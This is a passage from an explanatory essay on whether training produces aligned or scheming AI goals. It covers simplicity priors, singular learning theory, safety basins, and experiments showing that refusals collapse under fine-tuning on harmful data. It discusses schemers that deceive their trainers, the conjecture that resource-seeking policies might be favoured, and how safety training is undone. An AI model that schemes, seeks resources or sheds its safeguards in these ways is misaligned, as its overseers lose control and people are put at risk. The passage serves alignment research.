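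|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than each rival's | about one in a million |
| The same | 0.1% |
| 10 bits shorter | 51% |
| 20 bits shorter | 99.9% |

A difference of ten bits therefore roughly cancels a thousandfold difference in the number of goals. If the rivals have different lengths, the shortest matter most. For example, if the intended goal takes 10 bits, 999 rivals take 20 bits each, and one rival takes only 8, then the intended goal has a probability of 17% and the short rival 67%. The other 999 share the remaining 16%.

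Large numbers can still matter if many goals share part of their description. One commenter imagined a specification that reads "the goal is" and then takes whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. Say the shared part takes t bits and any string of m bits can complete it. There are then 2^m such goals, and their total weight is

2^m · 2^(−(t+m)) = 2^(−t)

Each goal has a small weight, but together they weigh as much as one goal described by the t shared bits alone, without the last m. Schemers form a class like this, since they could have almost any long-term goal. The intended goal outweighs the whole class only if its own description is shorter than t bits. The shared part would have to include the ability to plan and deceive, which might make t large. The commenter argued that a powerful system will have that ability whatever its goal, so it shouldn't count against schemers in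 particular.

In this form, counting goals and comparing their simplicity are the same argument. But these weights are still an assumption about how networks learn, and a difference of a few bits can reverse the result.

### How closely training resembles random sampling

For a real network, the natural weight of a function is the probability of getting it by choosing the network's weights at random. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training follows these probabilities. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. If f fits every example in the training set S, then

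P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit S. We could sample from this distribution by drawing random weights over and over and keeping only the networks that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues compared it with P_SGD(f | S), the probability that training from a random start ends at f. In effect, they compared the volume sense of an attractor with the flow sense.

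Their tasks had two possible labels, and the data included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. They identified each function by the labels it gave to a fixed set of test examples. With 100 test examples, there would be 2^100 possible functions. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks for a typical experiment and counted how often each set of labels appeared. They estimated P_B with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

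The two probabilities were strongly correlated, both for SGD and for several of its variants. Among functions that fit the training data, P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found a tiny fraction of these functions, which were simple, made few errors and had high probabilities. The naive count fails so badly in the addition example because the functions that fit the data are far from equally likely.

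Gradient training matches random sampling only approximately. Pakman and colleagues found that it did much better when data were scarce. The choice of optimiser may also matter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam partly undoes a network's bias toward simple functions, though Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between optimisers.

Mingard and colleagues measured functions, not goals. They defined each function as a list of labels for examples much like the ones in training, so two goals that differ only in unusual situations would count as one function. To compare goals, researchers would need test situations in which the goals conflict, such as mazes with the cheese away from its usual corner. They could then draw random networks, keep those that do well in the training mazes, and count how many go to the cheese in the test mazes. This might be possible for very small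 agents, but random sampling would almost never produce a competent language model.

Scherlis and Belrose can study language models because they start from a trained network and estimate the volume around it. They pick a random direction in weight space and measure the distance r they can move along it before the network's behaviour changes by a set amount. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to that average, so a few rare directions dominate it and a random sample misses them. So they favour directions in which behaviour changes slowly, which they can identify from information that optimisers such as Adam already store. Even with this correction, the method is more likely to underestimate the volume than to overestimate it by much.

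The volume V also gives a description length, −log₂ V, which is about 1.2 billion bits in their estimate for Pythia 31M. They found that this length grows as a language model trains, so training adds complexity when doing so lowers the loss. A goal with a long description could be learned in the same way if it lowered the loss.

In the example above, ten bits moved the intended goal from 0.1% to 51%. To compare two goals by this method, the difference between two estimates of around a billion bits would have to be accurate to a few bits. The method also compares networks by their behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, so a neighbouring network with a different goal counts as part of the same volume if it behaves the same way on those inputs.

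### How long is a description of human values?

Without a direct measurement, people have argued about how many bits it would take to specify the intended goal. One commenter on Soares's post listed the complexity of the true reward function and systematic errors in the data among the main obstacles to learning that function. Taken in isolation, human values do seem to need a long description. Someone writing them out from nothing would have to define injury, consent and honesty, and then handle many exceptions.

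But the length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*, which takes a whole book to write out but only a few words to request from someone who has memorised it. They also note that any way of assigning probabilities amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, so calling a goal simple means little until we specify the language. They suggest treating the information in a pretrained model's weights as given, and those weights already represent a great deal about what people value.

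Carlsmith uses this point to argue that schemers gain little from having simpler goals. He supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or at most a million weights per concept. A schemer would need these concepts too, since it has to know what its trainers want. A simpler goal can save it only the extra weights needed to direct its behaviour towards one concept instead of another. If the model has 2^50 concepts, each can have its own 50-bit label. At one weight per bit, pointing to a typical concept takes about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

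Whether 50 bits matter depends on why training would favour simple goals. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing weights for other uses, then 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. Carlsmith finds freeing weights the most convincing reason for simplicity to matter at all. But if training produces goals with probabilities proportional to 2^(−b), where b is the goal's length in bits, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times as likely. A good world model could therefore let the intended goal be stored in very few bits and still leave it very improbable. Giving every concept a 50-bit label would also give them all the same weight, so the argument would again depend on how many goals of each kind fit the training data.

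The labels can vary in length, though. An efficient code gives shorter labels to more frequently used concepts, so a concept that accounts for one in a thousand references needs only about 10 bits. Carlsmith doubts that a model trained to collect gold coins would end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, even if that were the simplest goal, because hydrogen played no part in training. If concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, the intended goal should be more likely, since developers choose examples to illustrate it. But close rivals, such as earning reward or pleasing the raters, should also be more likely.

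### Judging outcomes and caring about them

One can also argue that values are easier to learn than capabilities, because it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, is often just a small layer on top of an existing language model. If that model represents a text with 4,096 numbers, a linear layer needs only 4,096 weights to turn them into a score. Language models already judge ethical questions reasonably well, having learned from text in which people often discuss what they value.

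Uncertainty may also be less of a problem for judging outcomes than for acting. A cautious system can treat an unfamiliar outcome as bad and usually lose little, but acting effectively in an unfamiliar situation takes much finer judgement. And if a system's goal refers to concepts in its world model, improving the world model should help it apply the goal correctly. On this view, alignment should generalise further than capabilities, the reverse of what Soares predicted.

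The small size of reward models is good evidence that a description of human values can be short for a model that already understands people. But predicting what people would approve of is a capability, so the comparison shows that one capability is easier to learn than another, not that the system will act on its predictions. A language model trained hard enough against a reward model can also find answers that score highly but people would reject, especially if it is much more capable than the reward model.

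Soares made a similar distinction in a footnote. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to expect that an intelligence-enhanced chimp would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat only to maximise its genetic fitness. Likewise, a skilled swindler may understand exactly what the victim wants without wanting the victim to get it.

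A model's knowledge of human values can guide its behaviour only if training connects that knowledge to its choice of actions. Carlsmith thinks this may take very few extra weights, because training could reuse the ones that already represent those values. Once a model understands both pleasure and a subtle aesthetic ideal, pursuing the ideal might then take no more weights than pursuing pleasure. He acknowledges that this is speculative, since we can infer little from how complex a concept seems about how hard it is to turn into a goal.

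## What singular learning theory predicts about simple and aligned solutions

Giving a goal of b bits the weight 2^(−b) is an assumption about how networks learn. Singular learning theory derives a similar preference for simple solutions from the shape of the loss landscape, and it predicts how much data it takes to overcome that preference. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning, so its predictions concern the volume sense of an attractor. Whether they also hold for gradient descent is a separate question.

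### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the best setting of the weights, like the sides of a bowl. Fitting a straight line works this way, because any change to the line's slope or height changes its predictions. Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are usually singular, which means that some changes to the weights don't change what the network computes. The best settings then form curves or surfaces instead of a single point.

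A small example is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, so f(x) = abx, when the right answer is always 0. If x² averages 1, the loss is a²b², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form two crossing lines. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this loss to show how many more good settings a singular model has. The table compares it with a bowl-shaped loss on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1.

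| Loss | Area where the loss is at most ε | Share of the square when ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | πε | 0.008% |
| a²b² | 4√ε · (1 + log(1/√ε)) | 5.6% |

Apart from the logarithm, these areas shrink like ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the crossing lines. For a regular model with d weights, λ equals d/2, and for a singular one it can be much lower. Halving ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε is halved. A lower λ means a simpler solution and a broader basin, where breadth is the volume of low-loss weights.

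Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, calculated λ for networks in which each hidden neuron squares its input. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden neurons, a typical solution has

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

provided the network isn't too wide. Each neuron has d + p weights, minus one for the rescaling that leaves the output unchanged. Under similar conditions, a solution that in effect uses half the neurons has half the λ. Being simple here means using less of the network.

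### The free energy formula

Take a small region U of weight space around a solution u. Its share of the Bayesian posterior is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫_U ρ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

where ρ is the prior and n is the number of training examples, as before. Watanabe's free energy formula says that for large n

−log Z(U) ≈ n·L(u) + λ(u)·log n

The logarithms are natural, and a lower value means more posterior probability. In the integral, the factor e^(−nL(w)) becomes very small once the loss exceeds L(u) by much more than 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL(u)) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of L(u), which is about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of this product gives the formula's two terms. For example, for a single weight with loss w², the integral over all w is √(π/n), which gives ½ log n plus a constant. The full formula also has a term in log log n and a constant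 that depends partly on the prior.

Levine explains that the same coefficient, λ, also determines the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data, which is about λ/n when the model can represent the truth exactly. This result applies only to new data from the same distribution as the training examples.

### A simple misaligned solution against a complex aligned one

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, applied the formula to a choice between two solutions. Solution u is simple and misaligned. Solution v is complex and aligned, and it has a slightly lower loss because the training data specify the intended behaviour correctly. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log odds of the region U around u over the region V around v:

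log odds ≈ (λ(v) − λ(u))·log n − (L(u) − L(v))·n

The misaligned solution is therefore ahead as long as

n / log n < complexity gap / loss gap

If the complexity gap is 50 and the loss gap is 0.001, the right side is 50,000. n / log n reaches that value when n is about 670,000.

| Examples n | Complexity term, 50·log n | Loss term, 0.001·n | Log odds for the misaligned solution |
|---|---|---|---|
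| 1,000 | 345 | 1 | 344 |
| 50,000 | 541 | 50 | 491 |
| 670,000 | 671 | 670 | About 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,000 | −309 |

At first, more data increases the misaligned solution's lead, which peaks at 50,000 examples. The eventual switch to the aligned solution is abrupt. With 1% fewer examples than the switch point, the odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of the misaligned solution, and with 1% more they are about 500 to 1 against it.

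If the two solutions have the same loss, these two terms favor the simpler one at every n, though the constant terms could reverse the order when n is small. The odds in favor of the simpler solution grow as n^50, so each doubling of the data multiplies them by 2^50, or about 10^15. When nothing in the data distinguishes the intended goal from a simpler rival, more data of the same kind therefore makes the rival more likely.

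If alignment lowers the loss at all, enough data will favour it. The amount needed depends mainly on what fraction of examples distinguish the two solutions. A loss gap of 0.001 could mean that the aligned solution's loss is lower by 1 on one example in a thousand, in which case the 670,000 examples include about 670 informative ones. If only one example in a million is informative, the switch comes at about 1.04 billion examples, of which only about 1,040 are informative. Finding informative cases is therefore far more efficient than collecting data indiscriminately, which fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results with mazes.

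The formula can also explain why capability comes first without assuming that the intended goal is especially complex. Suppose a general skill adds 5,000 to λ and lowers the loss by 0.5. Solutions with the skill become favored over those without it at about 117,000 examples, while the aligned goal becomes favored only at 670,000. The skill is a hundred times as complex as the goal, but it lowers the loss five hundred times as much. In this example, the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment comes from how rarely the data test the goal.

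These numbers are all illustrative, and the formula is accurate only when n is large. How large depends on the loss. The earlier loss, (1 − c)² + ε(g − g₀)², has one term for skill and one for the goal. It is a bowl for any ε above zero, so λ = 1. But if ε = 0.001 and there are far fewer than a thousand examples, the data hardly constrain g, and the posterior behaves as if g were free and λ were 1/2. A coefficient calculated in the limit of large n can therefore be misleading when examples that distinguish between goals are rare.

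### Is the aligned solution the more complex one?

Nothing in the formula says that the aligned solution is the complex one. The result depends on which solution is simpler and which has the lower loss:

| | Aligned solution is simpler | Aligned solution is more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned solution has lower loss | Aligned at every n | Misaligned at first, aligned after the switch |
| Equal loss | Aligned at every n | Misaligned at every n |
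| Aligned solution has higher loss | Aligned at first, misaligned after the switch | Misaligned at every n |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for the right-hand column. They imagine developers specifying the intended behaviour in a constitution and thousands of pages of detail, covering edge cases and moral distinctions. A rule of thumb that complies on most inputs would probably use fewer effective parameters. They add that developers often compress a trained model to run it on a phone or a robot, which again gives up some accuracy for simplicity. But they didn't measure λ for an aligned or a misaligned model. Their argument depends on the difference in λ between the two solutions, and much of what a long specification describes may already be in the pretrained model, whatever its goal.

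The bottom row shows a displaced pull. If raters choose the flattering answer on 5% of questions, "give the accurate answer" is probably simpler than "give the accurate answer except where these raters prefer flattery". Training could then favour the intended behaviour at first and the version with exceptions as the data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues that has the same structure but doesn't involve alignment. Transformers had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. During training, they first approached a simple solution that generalised, which is the one most people would want, and then converged on a more complex one that relied on memorisation.

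### From the posterior to gradient descent

These predictions concern the posterior, but developers use gradient descent. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions training reaches after more steps resemble those the posterior favours at larger n. Mingard and colleagues found approximate agreement between training and random sampling, which supports such a link but doesn't prove it.

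There is a partial theory of how such a link could arise. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient flow with random noise added. Consider the loss a²b² again, starting on the line b = 0. The loss is zero all along this line, so without noise the weights would stay where they started. Noise keeps knocking b slightly away from zero. The gradient then pushes b back, but it also has a small component that pushes a towards zero, where the valley is wider. Averaging over the noise gives, approximately,

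da/dt = −1/a + noise

The drift grows without limit as *a* approaches zero, and the weights get trapped where the two lines cross, which is the most singular point in the landscape. Larsson's general result suggests that noise moves a network towards the most singular solutions it can reach without leaving the set of best settings.

This complicates the case of no pull, because with noise, a goal with zero gradient could drift towards whichever goal has the broader basin, if a low-loss path leads there. However, Larsson assumes the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The theory also excludes some common kinds of neuron, and Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to the limit he describes.

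Even if gradient descent eventually reaches the solution the posterior favours, it may take a long time. Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and much later suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Their small networks learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The memorising and generalising solutions both had nearly zero loss, but the posterior favoured the generalising one because it had the lower λ. The number of examples, n, stayed fixed throughout, so Cullen and colleagues warn against treating n as training time. The theory ranked the two solutions but didn't predict when training would move from one to the other.

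Researchers can still estimate λ for a network that gradient descent has produced. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual approach, which treats the area around the trained weights w* as a small Bayesian model of its own. A prior centred on w* keeps the weights nearby while they move at random, and the estimate is

λ ≈ nβ · (average loss nearby − L(w*))

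where β controls how strongly the loss confines the movement. The more freely the weights can move without raising the loss, the lower the estimate.

### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with the regret G(w), the gap between the average reward of the network's policy and the best possible average. With n now counting episodes, they proved that

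−log Z(U) ≈ n·G(u) + λ(u)·log n

The proof requires that no episode's return can exceed the best policy's average return from the same starting point. This condition holds if the environment contains no chance and the network can represent the best policy. It fails in a game with dice, where a lucky player can beat that average.

They tested the theory's broad predictions in a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese mazes. A mouse moves around an open 11 × 11 grid and gets a reward for reaching the cheese, and the reward shrinks the longer the mouse takes. In the run they show in most detail, the cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and at a random position in the rest. They describe the share of corner episodes as about a third, but the setting they report is 40%. Training went through three phases. The table gives the average estimate of λ across 25 runs.

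| Phase | Behaviour | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The behaviour was stable for long periods and then changed quickly. At each change, regret dropped sharply and λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts when a more complex policy with lower regret replaces a simpler one. Late in the third phase, λ slowly fell while the behaviour hardly changed, so training seems to have found simpler versions of the same policy.

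A developer who stopped training in the second phase would have a mouse that headed for the corner. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward distinguished the two goals in most episodes, but the mouse still learned the wrong one before further training corrected it. The second phase did not occur when the cheese was at a random position in 70% of episodes and the reward declined very slowly with time.

These results support the order of events better than they support the formula. Elliott and colleagues used regression to relate the timing of the change from the first phase to the second to their training settings, and didn't use the formula to predict when any of the switches would happen. Other theories in which networks learn simple behaviour first would also predict that complexity rises as regret falls. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, and it is unclear whether a language model's goals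 would develop in such distinct stages.

### Would training favour generally useful aims?

Elliott and colleagues draw several conclusions about alignment from the formula. On the usual view, they write, a policy that falls short of the best one does so because the optimiser was flawed or the developers ran out of computing power, and more training would refine it. On theirs, a qualitatively different and simpler policy may be the favoured one at the amount of data available. This matters for theoretical safety guarantees that assume training gets close enough to a best policy, which is safe. If the permitted regret is δ, a policy outside that limit can still be favoured if its λ is lower by more than

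δ · n / log n

With δ = 0.01 and a million episodes, the difference would have to exceed about 720.

Their most worrying example concerns aims that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or gaining control of the surroundings. If developers train an agent in many environments, the best policy recognises each one and tailors its behaviour to it. But acquiring resources or control may be part of success in many of these environments, and one policy that always does this may be simpler to represent than many tailored ones. The posterior might then favour it even though it has higher regret.

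The claim that a resource-seeking policy has a lower λ is a conjecture. Elliott and colleagues proved the formula under their stated conditions, but they did not prove this claim or train an agent to test it. They say only that such policies "may be simpler" and "might be preferred".

A rough calculation suggests when the conjecture would matter most. Suppose an agent trains equally often in K environments, and tailoring its behaviour to one of them adds 10 to λ and lowers the regret there by 0.1. The average regret falls by 0.1/K, so tailoring becomes worthwhile once n / log n exceeds 100K, where n is the number of episodes. This takes about 9,100 episodes for 10 environments (910 per environment) and about 1.4 million for 1,000 environments (1,400 per environment). Greater variety therefore prolongs the general policy's advantage mainly if developers don't collect proportionally more episodes.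 Penalising the agent for seizing resources where it shouldn't would also increase the difference in regret, so tailoring would become worthwhile after fewer episodes.

The same reasoning applies to capabilities, since a general method of planning may be simpler than many separate tricks. If so, this would support Soares's claim that training finds common structure. The formula favours any policy that reuses structure across environments, whether that structure is a way of reasoning or a dangerous aim.

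### Choosing data to make one solution simpler

Developers can change a solution's λ by changing the training data, so they may be able to influence which of two solutions a model learns, even when both fit the data perfectly. Wang and Murfet tested this on small transformers that classified strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed. They excluded from the training data every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them wrongly, such as "))((". Two rules therefore gave the right answer on every training example. Nested accepts only properly nested strings, while Equal-Count accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Testing a model on the excluded strings showed which rule it had learned.

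To find training examples that would affect the two solutions differently, Wang and Murfet used susceptibility, which measures how λ at a given solution changes when one example gets slightly more weight. They identified two kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for more of their length. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives a model no direct evidence about which rule the designer wants. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings, where a Nested model scores near 1 and an Equal-Count model near 0.

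| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings raised λ for Nested and barely changed it for Equal-Count, as intended, and all 100 models then learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise λ for Equal-Count. They lowered it for both solutions, but much more for Nested, so the models still shifted toward Nested as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may fail for changes this large.

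A second experiment varied how much weight certain words had in the training loss of a language model with 3 million parameters. These words repeat a pattern from earlier in the text, so a model can predict them with a circuit that copies what followed last time. Giving them no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form sooner. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because removing the examples that reward a circuit would probably make it less likely to form even if the theory were wrong.

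The bracket experiment is more relevant to alignment. It suggests that developers could favour the intended goal over a rival even if they don't know in which situations the two conflict. But it worked much better in one direction than the other, and the best intervention still left about half of the score for Nested missing. Wang and Murfet also needed trained models of both kinds to measure which examples to add, and they told the models apart with a test that exposes the difference. Developers of a language model would first need a comparable test for goals.

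## Does aligned behaviour survive further training?

Developers usually keep training a language model after it behaves well. They or their customers adjust it for new tasks, and later reinforcement learning can change it a great deal, so aligned behaviour has to survive further training. Soares predicted that growing competence would break it. Experiments on today's models can test the weaker claim that ordinary further training breaks it.

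### How far the weights can move

To find out how wide the aligned region is, researchers add random noise to a trained model's weights and see when its behaviour changes. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four openly available chat models. They chose a random direction d, scaled so that in each layer it was as long as the layer's own weights, and tested the models at

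w + αd

for a range of values of α. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. For small α the models refused about as often as before. Beyond a certain distance their refusals disappeared almost in a single step, although their writing was still fluent. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a "safety basin", where a basin is the volume of nearby weights with the same behaviour. Scores on exam questions in three subjects had no such flat region. They were highest at the original weights and declined gradually.

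Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise on newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and found basins for skills as well. They describe how pretraining creates a broad basin for basic language ability, and later training creates basins for safety, mathematics and coding close to it, some of them narrower. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basic one and the coding basin was smaller, but in Mistral the safety basin was much smaller. Larger models had wide flat regions, while in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, scores fell smoothly as the noise grew. Peng and colleagues also found that larger models had wider safety basins.

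By this measure, alignment doesn't generally occupy a narrower region than skills do. But refusing a harmful request can take only a few words and is much less demanding than writing a program, which may fail because of one wrong symbol. The test also measures refusals rather than goals, and models with very different goals could refuse the same requests.

The flat floor results partly from how researchers score answers. Suppose noise lowers a model's probability of refusing from 99% to 60%. If the model always gives its most likely response, it still refuses, and its score doesn't change until the probability falls below 50% and it complies. When Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers instead of marking each one right or wrong, the landscape was smooth. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin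 while the final answer stayed correct.

In any case, if a model behaves equally well throughout a flat basin, that behaviour does not pull the weights back to the centre when later training moves them away.

### Why random noise says little about training

Chen and colleagues tested random directions in the weight space of one Qwen model with about 7 billion weights. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight leaves the model's refusals unchanged in over 90% of all directions. They then searched for the most damaging direction, and along it every capability they measured collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

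Both results can hold because the model has so many weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 250

The noise spreads a step of length 250 over 7 billion dimensions, so the model typically moves only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. Training instead follows the gradient, and if the loss depends on whether the model refuses, the gradient points along the few directions that affect refusals. A model that still refuses after the random step can therefore stop refusing after a much shorter step along those directions.

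Chen and colleagues adapted a known theorem to give a guarantee that holds for every direction. Suppose that a model scores p on average when noise of standard deviation σ is added to its weights. After training has moved the weights a distance r, the noisy model still scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, values they established for the Qwen model's refusals, the guaranteed score falls to 50% when r is about 0.004. A single training step that changed each weight by just 0.00001 would cover a distance of about 0.8, or 200 times as far. The guarantee allows for the worst possible direction, so real training will usually do less damage, but the width of the basin alone can rule out very little.

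Further training in some directions does almost no harm to aligned behaviour. When Chen and colleagues moved the Qwen model's weights towards those of a version its developers had trained further on similar data, its refusals survived about as well as under random noise. Refusals survived only smaller moves in the direction of ordinary instruction data unlike the model's original training data. In the direction of harmful data, refusals collapsed quickly while knowledge, mathematics and coding remained intact.

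In the last result, the harmful data directly contradicted the model's refusals but not its arithmetic, so the apparent asymmetry between capabilities and alignment may come from the choice of data. For a fair comparison, researchers would also have to train a model on a small set of wrong sums and test whether it kept its mathematical ability.

Peng and colleagues similarly observed that a random direction is almost at right angles to the path of training, so they plotted the safety landscape along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Training on a small set of harmful examples took the model out of its safety basin, but it stayed inside when the training also included an equal number of safe examples.

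There is some evidence that the width of a basin predicts more than the theorem guarantees. Chen and colleagues widened the basin of a small model, with 127 million weights, by adding noise to the weights at each step of pretraining. Later fine-tuning then did less damage to the model's earlier abilities. The model had no safety training, so it is uncertain whether the method would protect alignment.

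### A return towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress a text x needs about

−log₂ p(x) bits

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text. Training to predict text is therefore the same as training to compress it. Ji and colleagues model a language model as a compressor of limited size that has to handle a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. When a little new data arrives, the compressor has to give up some accuracy on the old data, and it loses less in total if it gives up accuracy on the smaller set.

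They prove that, under their assumptions, the fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They call this tendency "elasticity" and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same force.

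The theorem treats the model as if it had been trained on all the data together. In practice, developers train on datasets in sequence, and the most recent data can have a large influence, which is why a small amount of alignment training works at all. The theorem also assumes that each dataset has a particular kind of heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues identify as its main limitation. The argument therefore needs support from experiments.

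In one test, researchers fine-tuned language models and saved three successive versions of each. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The researchers concluded that models resist moving away from pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to imitate.

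Ji and colleagues also tested what they call rebound. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of a small model that had been pretrained on more text.

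If this holds for much larger models, it supports a version of Soares's claim, because the scale that makes models capable would also make their alignment less durable. But the models are pulled towards whatever the pretraining text taught them, which need not be a goal that favours staying in operation. The opposite examples also pushed the models in the direction they moved, so the experiment can't cleanly separate a return to pretraining from ordinary learning.

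### A push away from current behaviour

A 2026 replication suggests a different mechanism. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) start from the fact that each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text and lowers the probability of whatever else the model was likely to write. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their formula, the change in a is proportional to

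a(1 − a) · [ −a·N⁺ + (1 − a)·N⁻ + D ]

Here D is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones, and negative in the reverse case. N⁺ measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, conditional on the answer being aligned, so it equals 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. N⁻ is the same quantity for misaligned answers.

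The first two terms are the rebound. When a = 0.9 and N⁻ = 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 if the model has only one way of giving an aligned answer, and −0.08, about eleven times weaker, if it has ten. When a is close to 0, the rebound is positive and pushes the model towards aligned answers. The formula has no separate term for pretraining, and it applies equally to aligned and misaligned behaviour.

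Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Models trained to be safe quickly lost that behaviour after further training on unsafe answers, and models trained to give misaligned answers lost theirs within a few steps of training on benign ones. As the formula predicts, safety lasted longer when the safety examples varied in style than when they followed a template, even if the later training data had nothing to do with safety.

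These results count against the idea that alignment is uniquely fragile. Behaviour learned late in training from a small dataset seems easy to reverse, whether it is good or bad. Elasticity would also predict that misaligned behaviour disappears, as long as the model behaved reasonably well to begin with.

Huang and colleagues also found an effect that elasticity doesn't explain. They trained models towards some behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training until all the models scored close to the original baseline, and then trained them towards the first behaviour again. The models that had trained longest in the first stage relearned it fastest. So models with similar test scores could respond differently to further training because of their histories. This was true of safe behaviour, the tone of film reviews and broadly misaligned behaviour. A developer who corrects a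 misaligned model may therefore leave it easier to misalign again.

Huang and colleagues say their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't directly measure its terms, which are too large to calculate for a language model. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they don't know whether it applies at the scale of commercial training.

### Does a good start last?

Path dependence means that the result of training depends on where it starts and the order in which things happen. In the loss with one term for skill and one for the goal, ε is the share of examples that test the goal. If two models start with different goals, their goals stay different when ε is zero and otherwise converge given enough training. Starting with a good goal is therefore most valuable when later training doesn't test goals.

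In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a start of this kind can come from what a model reads about AI. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI systems. One had ordinary web text. A second had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then described situations to each model and made it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in some of the questions but not others.

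| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
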